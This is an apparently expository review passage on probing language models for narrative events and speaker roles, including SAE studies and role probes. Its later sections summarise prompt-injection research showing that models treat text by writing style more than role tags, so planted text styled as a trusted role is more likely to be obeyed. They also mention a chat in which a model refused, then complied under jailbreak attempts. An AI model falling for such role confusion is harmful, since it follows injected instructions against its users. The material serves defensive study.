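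The researchers used ChatGPT to label 5,088 tokens, some of them short phrases, from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*, and they checked every label. About 70% of the tokens fell into a fifth category, "others". The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the tokens and tested it on the rest, using the 768-dimensional vector from BERT's final layer as input.

With such unequal categories, a probe can do well by ignoring the rare ones. Bei and colleagues therefore weighted each category c in training by

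w_c = N / (K × N_c)

where N is the number of training tokens, K = 5 is the number of categories and N_c is the number of training tokens in category c. Only 17 of the 3,561 training tokens were causal, so each of them had a weight of 41.89. A token in "others" had a weight of 0.28.

The table gives F1 and its two components, precision (the share of the probe's labels that were correct) and recall (the share of true cases it found).

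| Category | Test tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 353 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Time | 54 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Space | 41 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Causality | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Others | 1,071 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The probe labelled 94% of the test tokens correctly. As a control, the researchers replaced BERT's vectors with random ones of the same size and variance, and accuracy dropped to 47%. This comparison overstates the result, since answering "others" every time would be correct in 70% of cases. The control scores below that because its training heavily penalises mistakes on the rare categories.

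The random vectors also contain no information about words. "He" gets a new, unrelated vector each time it occurs, so the control probe can't learn that it refers to a character. A harder control would give every word one fixed random vector. Pronouns and proper nouns make up about 79% of the character tokens, and a probe could find most of those from the words alone. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling rules tie the categories to parts of speech, and suggest comparing against a probe based only on parts of speech next.

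The causality result rests on only 25 causal tokens in the whole dataset. These tokens cover seven different words, and 11 of the 25 are "for". In the test set, the probe found six of eight causal tokens and wrongly labelled about six others as causal. Since "for" is causal in some sentences and not in others, the probe may have used the context, but the sample is too small to be sure. The labels on "for" were also inconsistent across similar phrases.

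Bei and colleagues split the data by token, so words from the same sentence could appear in both the training and test sets. A probe tested this way may rely on repeated names or on peculiarities of a passage. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by assigning each story entirely to the training, validation or test set. It also reads activations only at the token that completes an event, and excludes tokens that already contain some of the following text.

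To test whether tokens in the same category have similar vectors, Bei and colleagues left out the tokens labelled "others" and grouped the rest into 12 clusters by distance. They compared the clusters with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for a perfect match. The result was 0.081, and they conclude that the categories overlap heavily in BERT's vector space.

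However, the low score alone does not show that the categories are mixed together, because a low score is hard to avoid in this setup. Character tokens make up 78% of the data, and splitting them across clusters lowers the index. Even if nine clusters of equal size contained only character tokens, and the other three each contained all of one remaining category, the index would be only about 0.11. The actual clusters were less pure than that. Eleven consisted mainly of character tokens, one consisted mainly of time tokens, and none consisted mainly of space or causality tokens.

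Even a perfect probe of this kind would not detect events. "While it baked" and "An hour later" in Mara's story are both time expressions, but the first continues the situation in the kitchen and the second ends it. To build a probe that distinguishes them, researchers would need to train it on labels that mark a change in time and test it on stories outside its training data.

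## Evidence for user and assistant separation in dialogue

Every token in a chat has a known speaker, whereas readers can disagree about where an event ends. Researchers can therefore apply a method without giving it role labels, then check whether it groups tokens by speaker. If it does, role, or something that varies with role, must be fairly prominent in what the method extracts.

### User and assistant tokens in UltraChat

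Lubana and colleagues recorded activations from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chats. To these activations they applied Temporal Feature Analysis and three standard SAEs, all trained only on the base model. The experiment therefore also tested how well these tools transfer to the instruction-tuned model, which SAEs have been reported to do in part.

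UMAP placed the tokens on a two-dimensional map, once for the raw activations and once for each code. User and assistant tokens have different symbols, and the tokens are coloured by position. The maps are based on all 1,000 conversations, but each plot shows only 100 to avoid clutter.

On the map of predictive codes, user and assistant tokens formed two distinct groups with a smooth border between them, and tokens progressed continuously from early to late positions. The SAE codes and the novel code formed diffuse clouds, with weaker separation between the roles and no clear order. Lubana and colleagues report that only the predictive code showed both patterns cleanly, which implies that the map of raw activations did not.

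The raw activations must still contain the speaker information that separates the two groups, because the predictive code comes entirely from them. A small role component can be hard to see in a UMAP plot.

### Measuring how much a path winds

Lubana and colleagues also connected the points of one conversation in reading order. The path of predictive codes had a tortuosity of about 2.0, compared with 25 to 30 for the SAEs and the novel code.

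Tortuosity comes from medicine, where it describes how much blood vessels wind. Lubana and colleagues cite work by Bullitt and colleagues, who defined three versions of it, as *Increased visceral arterial tortuosity in Marfan syndrome* explains. The simplest is the distance metric, the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. For points p₁ to p_n, *Microvascular Ultrasonic Imaging of Angiogenesis Identifies Tumors* gives it as

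distance metric = (‖p₂ − p₁‖ + ‖p₃ − p₂‖ + … + ‖p_n − p_{n−1}‖) / ‖p_n − p₁‖

A path that goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 3), across to (6, 3) and down to (6, 0) is 12 units long and its ends are 6 units apart, so it scores 2. A straight line scores 1, and a half circle scores about 1.57.

Another version adds up the angles of the path's turns and divides the sum by the path's length. The example path turns twice by 90°, or π radians in total, and scores π/12, about 0.26. Doubling the size of the drawing would reduce this score to 0.13 but leave the distance metric at 2. The third version counts the places where the curve switches from bending one way to bending the other.

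Lubana and colleagues do not say which version they used. If they used the distance metric, the predictive path was twice as long as the straight line between its ends, so calling it nearly the shortest route overstates how direct it was. The SAE paths would also be less chaotic than they look. If 350 points came in random order, each of the 349 steps would on average be as long as the distance between the two ends, and the score would typically be around 350. Assuming the conversation filled the window, a score of 25 to 30 means that the SAE codes also keep neighbouring tokens fairly close together.

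In a longer chat, a code that separates speakers could have high tortuosity, so low tortuosity is not evidence of separation. Suppose a code puts user tokens at one spot and assistant tokens at another, 10 units away. With one question and one answer, the path crosses once and its tortuosity is 1. With two questions and two answers, the path crosses three times, so it is 30 units long with its ends 10 units apart, and its tortuosity is 3. If the chat ends with another question, the path returns to where it began and its tortuosity becomes enormous. A code that separates speakers well can therefore follow a nearly straight path only in a conversation with very few turns.

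### Speaker or position

In their first 350 tokens, most UltraChat conversations contain a single question and answer, and none has more than four turns. User tokens therefore come mostly at the start and assistant tokens mostly after them, so a representation that tracked only position would also appear to separate the speakers.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose the opening question is between 20 and 100 tokens long, with every length equally likely, and the answer fills the rest of the window. A rule that labels the first 60 tokens "user" and all later ones "assistant" would mislabel about 20 tokens per conversation. It would label 94% of tokens correctly without using the activations.

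Position is a serious alternative explanation. Lubana and colleagues found that activations change with position, and the map of predictive codes runs clearly from early to late tokens. The two groups could be the beginning and the rest of that sequence.

As with the stories, averaging over earlier tokens could also produce the smooth border. If every token had equal weight, a 60-token question would still make up three quarters of the average 20 tokens into the answer. The predictive code would therefore move gradually from one group to the other, even if the model's activations changed abruptly when the assistant began. Unequal weights would have a similar effect as long as the question kept some of the weight.

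Researchers train role probes by placing identical text under different role tags. Lubana and colleagues did not do this, so the code could also be separating the speakers by their writing style.

Finally, Lubana and colleagues judge the separation by eye from a map and report no measure of how well the codes distinguish the roles. They could have predicted each token's role from its nearest neighbours in other conversations, measuring distances between the codes themselves rather than between their positions on the map. They would need to score user and assistant tokens separately, because always answering "assistant" would be correct for 83% of tokens in the example above.

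Follow-up questions would provide a better test of whether the predictive code follows the speaker or the position. A token at position 320 in a follow-up question has the same speaker role as a token at position 30 in an opening question, and the same position as a token at position 320 in a long answer from another chat. Its code should resemble that of the opening question if the code follows the speaker, and that of the answer if it follows position. Comparing user and assistant tokens at the same positions across many chats would measure the effect of speaker role with position held fixed.

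Averaging all tokens equally would fail the test. After a 60-token question, a 240-token answer and a 40-token follow-up question, about 71% of the average would still come from the assistant's tokens, so the follow-up question would look like part of the answer. If the predictive code instead grouped the follow-up question with the opening question, neither position nor equal averaging could explain the result.

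The 2025 version of *Priors in Time* does not report such a comparison. Some of its conversations have a second user turn within the window, so the existing data might support a small version of the test. Longer excerpts would provide many more cases.

### Turns as a repeating cycle

An informal experiment with a small, 16-layer Llama model used 50 longer chats, each with five rounds of one user turn and one assistant turn. Because the roles alternate, whether text comes early or late in a chat no longer corresponds to who is speaking.

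The experiment tested two ways the model might represent a token's place within a round: as a position on a straight line, starting again at the beginning of each round, or as a position on a circle. Each token received a phase p, which rose from 0 to 0.5 during the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 during the assistant's. One linear probe predicted p, and another predicted sin(2πp) and cos(2πp), the coordinates of a point on a circle. This part of the experiment was supervised, because the labels came from the known turns.

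Both probes did better than always guessing the average, by about the same amount. As a control, the experimenter shuffled the activations but not the labels, and neither probe then beat the average. A principal component analysis, which uses no labels, also yielded a pair of components along which the activations traced a noisy ellipse over each round, but the experimenter used the phase labels to choose that pair. Since both a line and a circle seemed to fit, the proposed shape was a helix, which combines the two.

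These results are preliminary. Shuffling removes every connection between an activation and its place in the chat, including those due to vocabulary, punctuation and role tags, so the control rules out chance but does not show that the model tracks turns as such. Role alone could also account for much of a probe's success. If tokens were spread evenly over the round, a probe that used only role could predict 0.25 for the user and 0.75 for the assistant, and would explain 75% of the variance in p.

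The linear probe's predictions rose steadily within assistant turns, so it detected more than the speaker. But answers also tend to begin and end with different phrases, which could have influenced its predictions. Llama's position encoding might contribute too, because it rotates vectors at fixed rates, some of which could match the typical length of a round.

Even if both shapes are real, the data do not quite show a helix. A helix moves along its axis as it turns, which would require a component that keeps increasing from one round to the next, but the phase labels return to zero at the start of each round. Also, one model wrote both sides of every chat, and the experiment did not change any activations to test whether the model uses the pattern.

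### Features that describe a whole turn

Another approach starts from known turns and asks what each one is like as a whole. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations x_t over all tokens t in a turn T:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} x_t

They then train an SAE to reconstruct x̄, so a turn of any length gets one code of the same size. Suppose one component of the activations is 1 throughout a 100-token answer because the tone is enthusiastic, and another is 1 only at the word "neuron". In the average, the first is still 1 and the second shrinks to 0.01. Training therefore favors features for tone over features for single words.

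Der and colleagues trained this SAE on about 1.58 million turns from real chats, using activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared it with an ordinary SAE trained on the 266 million individual tokens of the same chats. Each SAE had 32,768 features and used about 128 at a time.

On new turns, the turn-averaged SAE reconstructed turn averages with a normalised error of 0.097, compared with 0.355 for the ordinary SAE. On individual tokens, the ordinary SAE's error was 0.162 and the turn-averaged SAE's was 1.799, which is worse than the error of 1 from always outputting zero. Turn averages are therefore quite unlike the token activations they are computed from.

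In one example, the assistant claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the right answer is 88). One of the turn-averaged SAE's active features was for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. Der and colleagues picked this example because the contrast was clear, so they also ran tests on 2,000 turns.

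In one test, a language model compared lists of feature descriptions and chose the one that described a turn more completely. It chose the list from the turn-averaged SAE in 87.9% of the comparisons that included it. In another test, the model used a list to pick the right turn out of ten texts. It succeeded 73.9% of the time using turn-averaged features and 95.0% using the ordinary features with the highest peak activations. Averaging evidently preserves the general character of a turn but loses the details that help identify it.

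Some of the advantage in completeness may come from how Der and colleagues obtained the descriptions. The model that wrote the descriptions was given whole turns for turn-averaged features, but text with individual tokens highlighted for ordinary features. They also built a nested SAE, which learns both kinds of feature. About 99% of its most active features were turn-level, but their descriptions were written from highlighted tokens, and lists of these descriptions won at most 31.5% of comparisons. The nested SAE also had only half as many turn-level features, which may have lowered its win rate too.

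Training an SAE on activations averaged over each turn cannot show that activations change when the speaker changes, because researchers supply the turn boundaries. The method also works without turns, since Der and colleagues averaged over documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens and found sensible features for the documents' topics. To test whether turns are natural units, they could train the same SAE on stretches of equal length that begin and end in the middle of turns. If true turns were easier to reconstruct, some pattern in the activations would have to match the turn boundaries.

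The method's main benefit is that it makes attribution graphs smaller. These graphs estimate how much each feature affects later features and the model's output, and they grow with the number of tokens. For a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, Der and colleagues calculate about 128,000 possible nodes across four layers with an ordinary SAE, but about 5,000 with turn averages.

They used such a graph on a 14-turn chat in which the model refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. The graph connected the repetition to features for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to override a model's safety rules) and nuclear weapons. When they changed features directly in 300 other chats, the effects correlated with the graphs' estimates, though less closely for turn averages than for ordinary features.

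### The Assistant, its personas and story characters

In the assistant role, a model can answer as itself, play a part the developer assigns, or write a story with characters who speak. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features across these settings, which they call Assistant, Roleplay and Story. They did not compare the assistant with the user, since the model writes as the assistant in all three.

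Danilov and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 34 layers, and existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for layers 9, 17 and 22. The dataset contained 7,500 Assistant samples, 30,000 Roleplay samples and 5,000 Story samples. The four roleplay personas were a janitor at a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. In the Assistant and Roleplay settings, the user's messages expressed one of 25 emotions, because the researchers expected emotional exchanges to bring out differences between speakers.

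The researchers collected features from two groups of tokens. The first was the five tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, including the role tags. The second was "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply. The researchers then removed features that were rarely active or about equally common in all settings, as well as turn-boundary features that disappeared when they reworded the instructions.

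Finally, they strengthened and weakened each remaining feature while the model generated text, and kept only those with a consistent effect. This left 108 features in layer 9, 225 in layer 17 and 196 in layer 22, out of more than 11,000 in each layer. The table shows how many were present in both settings of each pair. It leaves out features that were most active at "you", because the Story prompts had no comparable word.

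| Settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| All features compared | 101 | 206 | 188 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of features associated with the Assistant and add their own. In later layers, the added features include some for style and some for subjects such as animals or teaching. They also conclude that story characters lack this core.

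The most direct evidence comes from features that, when strengthened, make the model behave more like the Assistant, for example by offering help or admitting to being an AI. In layers 17 and 22, none of the surviving features of this kind was active in the Story setting, while there was still some activity for personas. But there were only five such features in layer 17 and two in layer 22. In layer 9, which had eight, their share of activity was about the same for Story (27%) as for the Assistant (26%).

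The filtering also makes it hard to find features shared by all three settings. Danilov and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each feature was spread across six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and Story), and removed features that scored above 0.95. If the measure runs from 0 to 1, as this threshold suggests, a feature equally common in all six categories scores 1 and is removed, while one equally common in the Assistant and all four personas but absent from Story scores log 5 / log 6, or about 0.90, and is kept. The remaining features can therefore show what the personas share with the Assistant but not with stories, but they exclude much of what all three might share.

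The choice of prompts also makes the same result more likely. Two thirds of the user messages in the Assistant setting appear unchanged in the Roleplay setting, with only a line such as "You are X" added before them. The Story prompts instead ask for a story about an everyday concept. The tokens between turns come before the model has written anything, so in most Story samples no character has spoken yet. Features at those tokens may reflect the task of starting a story, since about 60% of the features found only in Story disappeared when the model had to continue an existing story instead.

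A better comparison would give a story character and a roleplay persona the same emotional message and examine the first words of their replies. If the Assistant's features were still absent from the character's reply, the difference could not come from the request or the start of the story.

Some of the results do not depend on comparing stories with roleplay. Danilov and colleagues tried strengthening four layer 9 features after a persona had already replied. For three of them, the model dropped the persona and began commenting on the task as the Assistant, but only if the change covered at least part of a later user message.

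They also found features that distinguish the detached Assistant from a model absorbed in a part or a story. These features sometimes became active in the ordinary Assistant setting when a user expressed strong emotion, and the replies turned theatrical even though the role tag stayed the same. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B, which they used to check their main findings, drifted into it over several turns.

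## Probes trained to read off the speaker's role

A trained classifier can find information that a map or a clustering algorithm misses. Wu and Xiong (2020), in *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, found this with GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. When they clustered these models' vectors without labels, the clusters matched users' intents and similar categories worse than those of almost any other model they tested, yet classifiers trained on the same vectors did quite well. But a classifier trained on role labels will use anything that varies with role, including what the speakers talk about, so its results depend heavily on the training text.

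### Agents and customers in call transcripts

An early study, *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts* (Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa, 2021), used call-centre conversations to test whether BERT and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, encode the speaker's role. The paper describes three roles, the agent, the customer and the automated voice that answers the call, but its dataset for this task contained only agents and customers. The labels came from the call audio, which had a separate channel for each speaker.

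A linear probe received one vector for each utterance. The researchers trained it on 10,000 examples, split equally between agents and customers, and tested it on 2,000 more. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on sequences of up to four words, without using a language model.

| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 for speaker role |
|---|---|
| Word sequences only | 79.75 |
| BERT | 79.18 |
| RoBERTa | 78.45 |
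| RoBERTa trained further on written dialogue | 79.39 |
| RoBERTa trained further on speech transcripts | 83.98 |

With two equally common roles, guessing would score about 50. The probes on BERT and RoBERTa score far higher, but no better than the word-sequence baseline. The paper's examples show why the words reveal so much about the role. In one, an agent explains that the customer can cancel at any time, and in another, a customer complains that somebody told them to call back today. A probe can tell these apart by their content even if the model does not represent speaker role.

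Further training on speech transcripts, about half of them from real calls, raised the score by roughly four points over the baseline. The model may have learned something about roles, or it may have become better at representing the phrases agents typically use. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data in which the same words appear in both roles. Larger samples of natural calls would not be enough, because agents and customers would still say different things.

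### Identical text under different role tags

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell built their role probes for *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* on this principle. For each model, they took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma 3, two large collections of training text for language models. They placed each passage once under each of five role tags: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (where some models write out their working before they answer). This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens.

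One snippet, the heading "Beginners BBQ Class!", appears in five versions with different role tags, for example once as a user's message and once as a tool's output. The word "BBQ" is the same in all five, so any systematic difference between its activations must come from the tags.

Some models place their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so an answer always follows a reasoning block. A probe could therefore recognise answers by their distance from that block or by their later position. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues filled the block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the other versions. They excluded the filler and the tags from the training data, so the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on ordinary words.

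For each layer, they trained a multinomial logistic regression, which turns an activation h into a probability for every role r:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_q exp(w_q · h + b_q)

Here w_r is a learned vector of weights for role r, b_r is a learned constant, and the sum runs over all the roles q. If reasoning gets a score of 3 and each of the other four roles gets 0, the probability of reasoning is e³ / (e³ + 4), or about 83%. The probabilities always add up to 1 and there is no option for "none of these", so the probe divides the probability among the roles even when the text has no tags.

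Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it identified roles accurately on neutral text held back from training and also identified them in real conversations, which were absent from its training data. They argue that a probe that fails on real conversations has probably learned a quirk of the artificial data.

The requirement about real conversations favours probes on which tags and writing style have similar effects, which is also the main result the researchers report. In a correctly tagged conversation, tags and style indicate the same role, so a probe that responds to both passes more easily. A probe that responded only to tags might also pass, but one on which style had the opposite effect to tags would fail.

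The method works better for some roles than for others. The researchers' write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that user and assistant text were clearly separable in every model they tried, while reasoning was less often separable. Separation was especially good in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and most of the detailed results come from that model.

### Role probabilities in real conversations

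In the simplest demonstration, a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes and then where and when a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant them. The model reasons before each answer. Ye and colleagues ran this conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single pair of user tags. The table shows the average probability that the middle-layer probe gave to the original role of each stretch of text.

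| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With the correct tags, the probe separates the roles well, giving user and assistant text only a 3% and 5% probability of being reasoning. Removing the tags barely changes the results, even though the probe learned only from the effect of tags. Even when reasoning and answers are inside user tags, the probe gives them only a 2% and 1% probability of being user text.

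The researchers attribute this to style, meaning the wording and syntax typical of each role. Even a single space can matter. In this model's template, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and becomes a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. Only the version without the space strongly raises the probability of reasoning.

However, "style" may be too narrow a word for what remains when the tags are removed. Ye, posting as charlescye, confirmed that the model processed each version of the conversation as a whole, so every token had its full context. The untagged chat still contains a question, some deliberation about it, and an answer. An activation could therefore reflect a passage's place in the exchange as well as its wording. Shuffling the passages, or running each one alone, would help separate the two.

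A larger test covered four models and 200 conversations from two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. Ye and colleagues kept the messages written by people and had each model generate its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in that model's usual voice. They then compared correctly tagged conversations with copies placed entirely inside tool tags. The results for the users' messages are as follows:

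| Model | User probability, user tags | Tool probability, user tags | User probability, tool tags | Tool probability, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Under tool tags, the user probability stays between 76% and 88%, whereas it would fall to about 0 if the tags determined the result. The assistant's replies are even less affected and keep an assistant probability of 85% to 98%. The pattern is similar across the layers of each model, so later layers do not restore the role given by the tags.

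The tags still have an effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user probability is about 20 times the tool probability under user tags, but only about 4 times under tool tags. In Nemotron-3-Nano, the ratio falls from about 17 to about 4. The activations therefore carry some trace of the tool tag, but one too weak to change the most probable role.

The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the probe learned its constants b_r from web text, and activations from conversations may differ from those of web text in ways unrelated to role. That would shift the probabilities for every conversation, whatever its tags. Comparing the same message under two tags avoids much of this problem, because the shift affects both versions. This comparison supports the claim that style affects what these probes detect more than tags do, but it does not support the claim that the models ignore tags.

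In separate security experiments, models were more likely to obey planted text when the probes gave it a high probability of belonging to a trusted role.

### Whether style and tags share one feature

Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the models use a single internal feature to represent both text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. They qualify this in a footnote, saying the two are the same "up to overlapping linear projections". In the write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they say that tags and style project to the same linear direction, style more strongly than tags.

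The modest version does not imply the stronger one, because a linear probe reduces an activation to one score per role, and two different signals can raise the same score. For example, suppose a model's activations each have two numbers. A reasoning tag adds (1, 1) to each activation and a user tag adds (−1, −1). Reasoning-like style adds (5, 0), user-like style adds (−5, 0), and neutral text adds nothing.

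A probe trained on neutral text sees only the effect of the tags. If both numbers are equally noisy, the best it can do is add them up and predict "reasoning" when the sum is positive. On text with a recognisable style, it gives these results:

| Style | Tag | Activation | Sum | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning | (6, 1) | 7 | Reasoning |
| Reasoning | User | (4, −1) | 3 | Reasoning |
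| User | Reasoning | (−4, 1) | −3 | User |
| User | User | (−6, −1) | −7 | User |

The predictions follow style every time, as in the gardening chat. But the second number identifies the tag in all four rows, and a later layer could use it. The probe misses this because training on neutral text didn't penalize it for using the first number. So although a probe can't learn style when the text is held constant, its direction can still overlap with style.

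Researchers could look for such a second number in real models by putting user messages, answers and reasoning under every possible tag, in equal numbers, and training a new probe to predict the tag. Style would then not help predict the tag, so the probe would have to rely on a direction that depends on the tag alone. If the new probe worked on unseen conversations, the models would have information about tags that is separate from style. If it failed even with plenty of data, the case for a single shared feature would be much stronger.

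A small replication offers some evidence about the overlap. Mogford rebuilt the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction but not of the same size. He then compared activations for imitation reasoning with those for the same argument rewritten in plainer language. About 95% of the difference lay outside the directions the role probe uses.

The role probe therefore misses most of the difference between the two styles. This is not surprising, since a change of style affects vocabulary, grammar and rhythm, and the model has to represent all of these to predict the next word. If Mogford's percentage refers to squared length, the remaining 5% is still well above chance. Five roles give a probe at most four independent directions for telling them apart, and in a space with a few thousand dimensions, four randomly chosen directions would on average capture well under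 1% of the squared length of a difference.

In reply to Mogford, charlescye agreed that the probes' directions are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and not the vector that causes the model's behaviour. This description is reasonable, but it assumes that there is a single internal role feature to measure. The probe results are also compatible with several signals, such as wording, tags and position, that happen to overlap in the directions the probes use.

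### Position and the system role

Position seems to affect the probes much as style does. Developers normally place the system message at the start of a conversation, so a model could learn to associate early text with the system role. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b by removing the tags from 200 conversations, shuffling the turns, and inserting the model's usual system message, with correct system tags, at token 100.

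The tags were not decisive. The system probability was close to 100% for untagged text at the very beginning, then fell almost steadily. The tagged system message, which began at token 100, got only about 5%, similar to the untagged text just before it. When the system message came first, the system probability again fell quickly with position.

The probe could not have learned to associate early position with the system role from its training data, because every passage appeared at the same positions under all five tags. The association must therefore come from the model's activations. But the invented two-number model applies here too. Lubana and colleagues found that activations change with position in any text, and some of that change may lie along the direction the probe uses for the system role. The model could still record the system tag separately.

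The published comparison is between the system message and different, untagged text. A more precise test would place the same message at the same position, with system tags in one copy and user tags in the other, so that any difference in system probability would be due to the tags. The researchers also caution that developers train models to use system messages in very different ways, and they leave other models to future work.

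### Shortcuts in learning to separate roles

Models rely on style and position, probably because both predict role well in ordinary training data. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned, or trained further, to keep roles apart. They found that this training can teach models shortcuts based on the type of task or the position of the text.

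A task shortcut can arise when role tags are redundant. Suppose every training example has a system message that asks for a translation and a user message that contains the passage to translate. A model can get all of these right by following the translation request, whichever role it comes from, so training doesn't force it to use the tags. If a user message then asks for a translation while the system message asks for a summary, the model may wrongly follow the user message.

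Position provides a similar shortcut. If the system message always comes first during training, "follow the earliest instruction" and "follow the system message" produce identical answers. Researchers have to test the model on conversations where the two rules produce different answers to tell which one it has learned, because either rule would give the same accuracy on more examples of the usual kind.

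The probes of Kumar and colleagues can therefore predict role from the content of the call transcripts, just as a language model can predict it from content during fine-tuning. Careful probe training removes this shortcut for the probe, but it cannot remove a shortcut that the language model has already learned. The gardening results may be an example of such a learned shortcut.

### Marking the role of every token

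Some researchers try to make roles easier for a model to represent by changing its input vectors. Role tags occur only at the edges of a message, so for a token in the middle of a long message, the model has to get the role by attending to a tag that may be hundreds of tokens away, whereas the wording is available locally. If the role were part of every token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, the model would not have to retrieve it from a distant tag.

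Instructional segment embeddings, a proposal by a different Wu and colleagues (2024), do this by addition. If e_t is the ordinary embedding of token t and s_r is a learned vector for role r, the model receives

e_t + s_r

The same s_r is added to every token in a message. Another proposal, ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues (2025), distinguishes instructions from data by rotating the embeddings of the data tokens. Rotating the vector (3, 1) by 90°, for example, gives (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. The same word therefore has clearly different embeddings as an instruction and as data.

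Instructional segment embeddings seem to help somewhat. Wu and colleagues reported that the embeddings raised average accuracy under attack by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Some vulnerability remained, and adding a role marker to the input does not guarantee that the model will rely on it. During training, style would still predict role nearly as well as the marker, so the model could continue to use style. Training examples in which the two disagree would favor using the marker.

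Role probes would be a natural way to study such models, although a probe could detect s_r even if the model didn't use it. The gardening test with mismatched styles would be more informative. If a probe assigned a high user probability to reasoning-like text in a user message, that would at least show that the marker had become stronger than style in the activations.

### Predicting the end of a turn

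Other probes predict when the current speaker will stop. In their study of call transcripts, Kumar and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict from an utterance if the speaker would continue or hand over to the other party. BERT scored 65.26 and RoBERTa trained on speech transcripts scored 67.45, compared with 58.29 for word sequences alone. These scores are lower than those for speaker role, but here the language models do improve on word sequences alone.

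Text transcripts leave out most of the timing, which matters a great deal in speech. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) examined Moshi, a full-duplex speech model, which can listen and speak at the same time. A full-duplex model doesn't need role tags, because it receives its own speech and the other party's as separate streams. Turns are also less clearly separated than in a written chat, since both parties can talk at once.

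The researchers connected two copies of Moshi so that each received the other's audio. One played an agent and the other a client making a medical appointment. They generated 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, varying the noise on the line, how readily the models spoke, and whether each copy had received extra training. They recorded the activations in the final layer of Moshi's main network throughout every conversation.

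One probe predicted whether a stretch of speech was about to end in a silence of at least 80 milliseconds. Another predicted, only at such endings, whether the same speaker would continue or the other would take over. Only the second prediction is about turns, since the first counts a mid-sentence pause as an ending even though the turn hasn't changed.

The probes used activations from up to 1.92 seconds before the event, so that they could not rely on a silence that had already begun. For each prediction, the researchers tested activations from both the speaking copy and the listening copy. The speaking copy's activations might reflect what it was about to do, whereas the listening copy could only infer the speaker's next action from what it had heard.

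Probes trained on either kind of activation predicted better than chance, which the researchers estimated by training probes on shuffled labels. The probes did better when the line was free of noise. Predictions from earlier activations were less accurate, but accuracy fell more slowly for changes of speaker than for pauses. This would make sense if a change of speaker depends on the course of the conversation and a pause depends on the next few words. Training the model further made little difference.

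These results are weaker evidence about single activations than results from a linear probe would be, because the probes were LSTMs, small networks that carry information from one moment to the next. An LSTM can track how long someone has been speaking even if no single activation contains that information, and people are presumably more likely to stop soon the longer they have spoken. A control probe given only the time since the last change of speaker would show how much this timing contributes.

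The conversations were also very similar, with the same opening prompt and the same kind of appointment. Each probe was trained on 32 of them and tested on eight others. Accuracy stayed above chance even at the longest delays, but Riera and colleagues call this an optimistic estimate. They suspect that the probes learned the typical rhythm of these short calls, and they expect the advantage over chance to shrink in more varied conversations.

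The two copies' activations also became similar during a conversation, although one was usually speaking while the other listened. The researchers measured this with centred kernel alignment, which Lubana and colleagues used to compare similarity maps. Without noise, the alignment averaged about 0.5 between the two copies at the same moment and about 0.25 with one recording shifted by a long delay. With heavy noise, it stayed below 0.1 at long delays. Much of what the final layer represents therefore seems to concern the shared conversation and its timing, whichever copy is speaking.

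## Interventions that test whether models use this structure

A probe may be able to read speaker role from a model's activations, and a clustering algorithm may be able to group tokens by event, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a model reads "An hour later" in Mara's story, its activations shift along a direction that a probe has linked to new scenes, and it then predicts words about a bus stop. Both the shift and the prediction follow from that phrase, so the model might make the same prediction without the shift.

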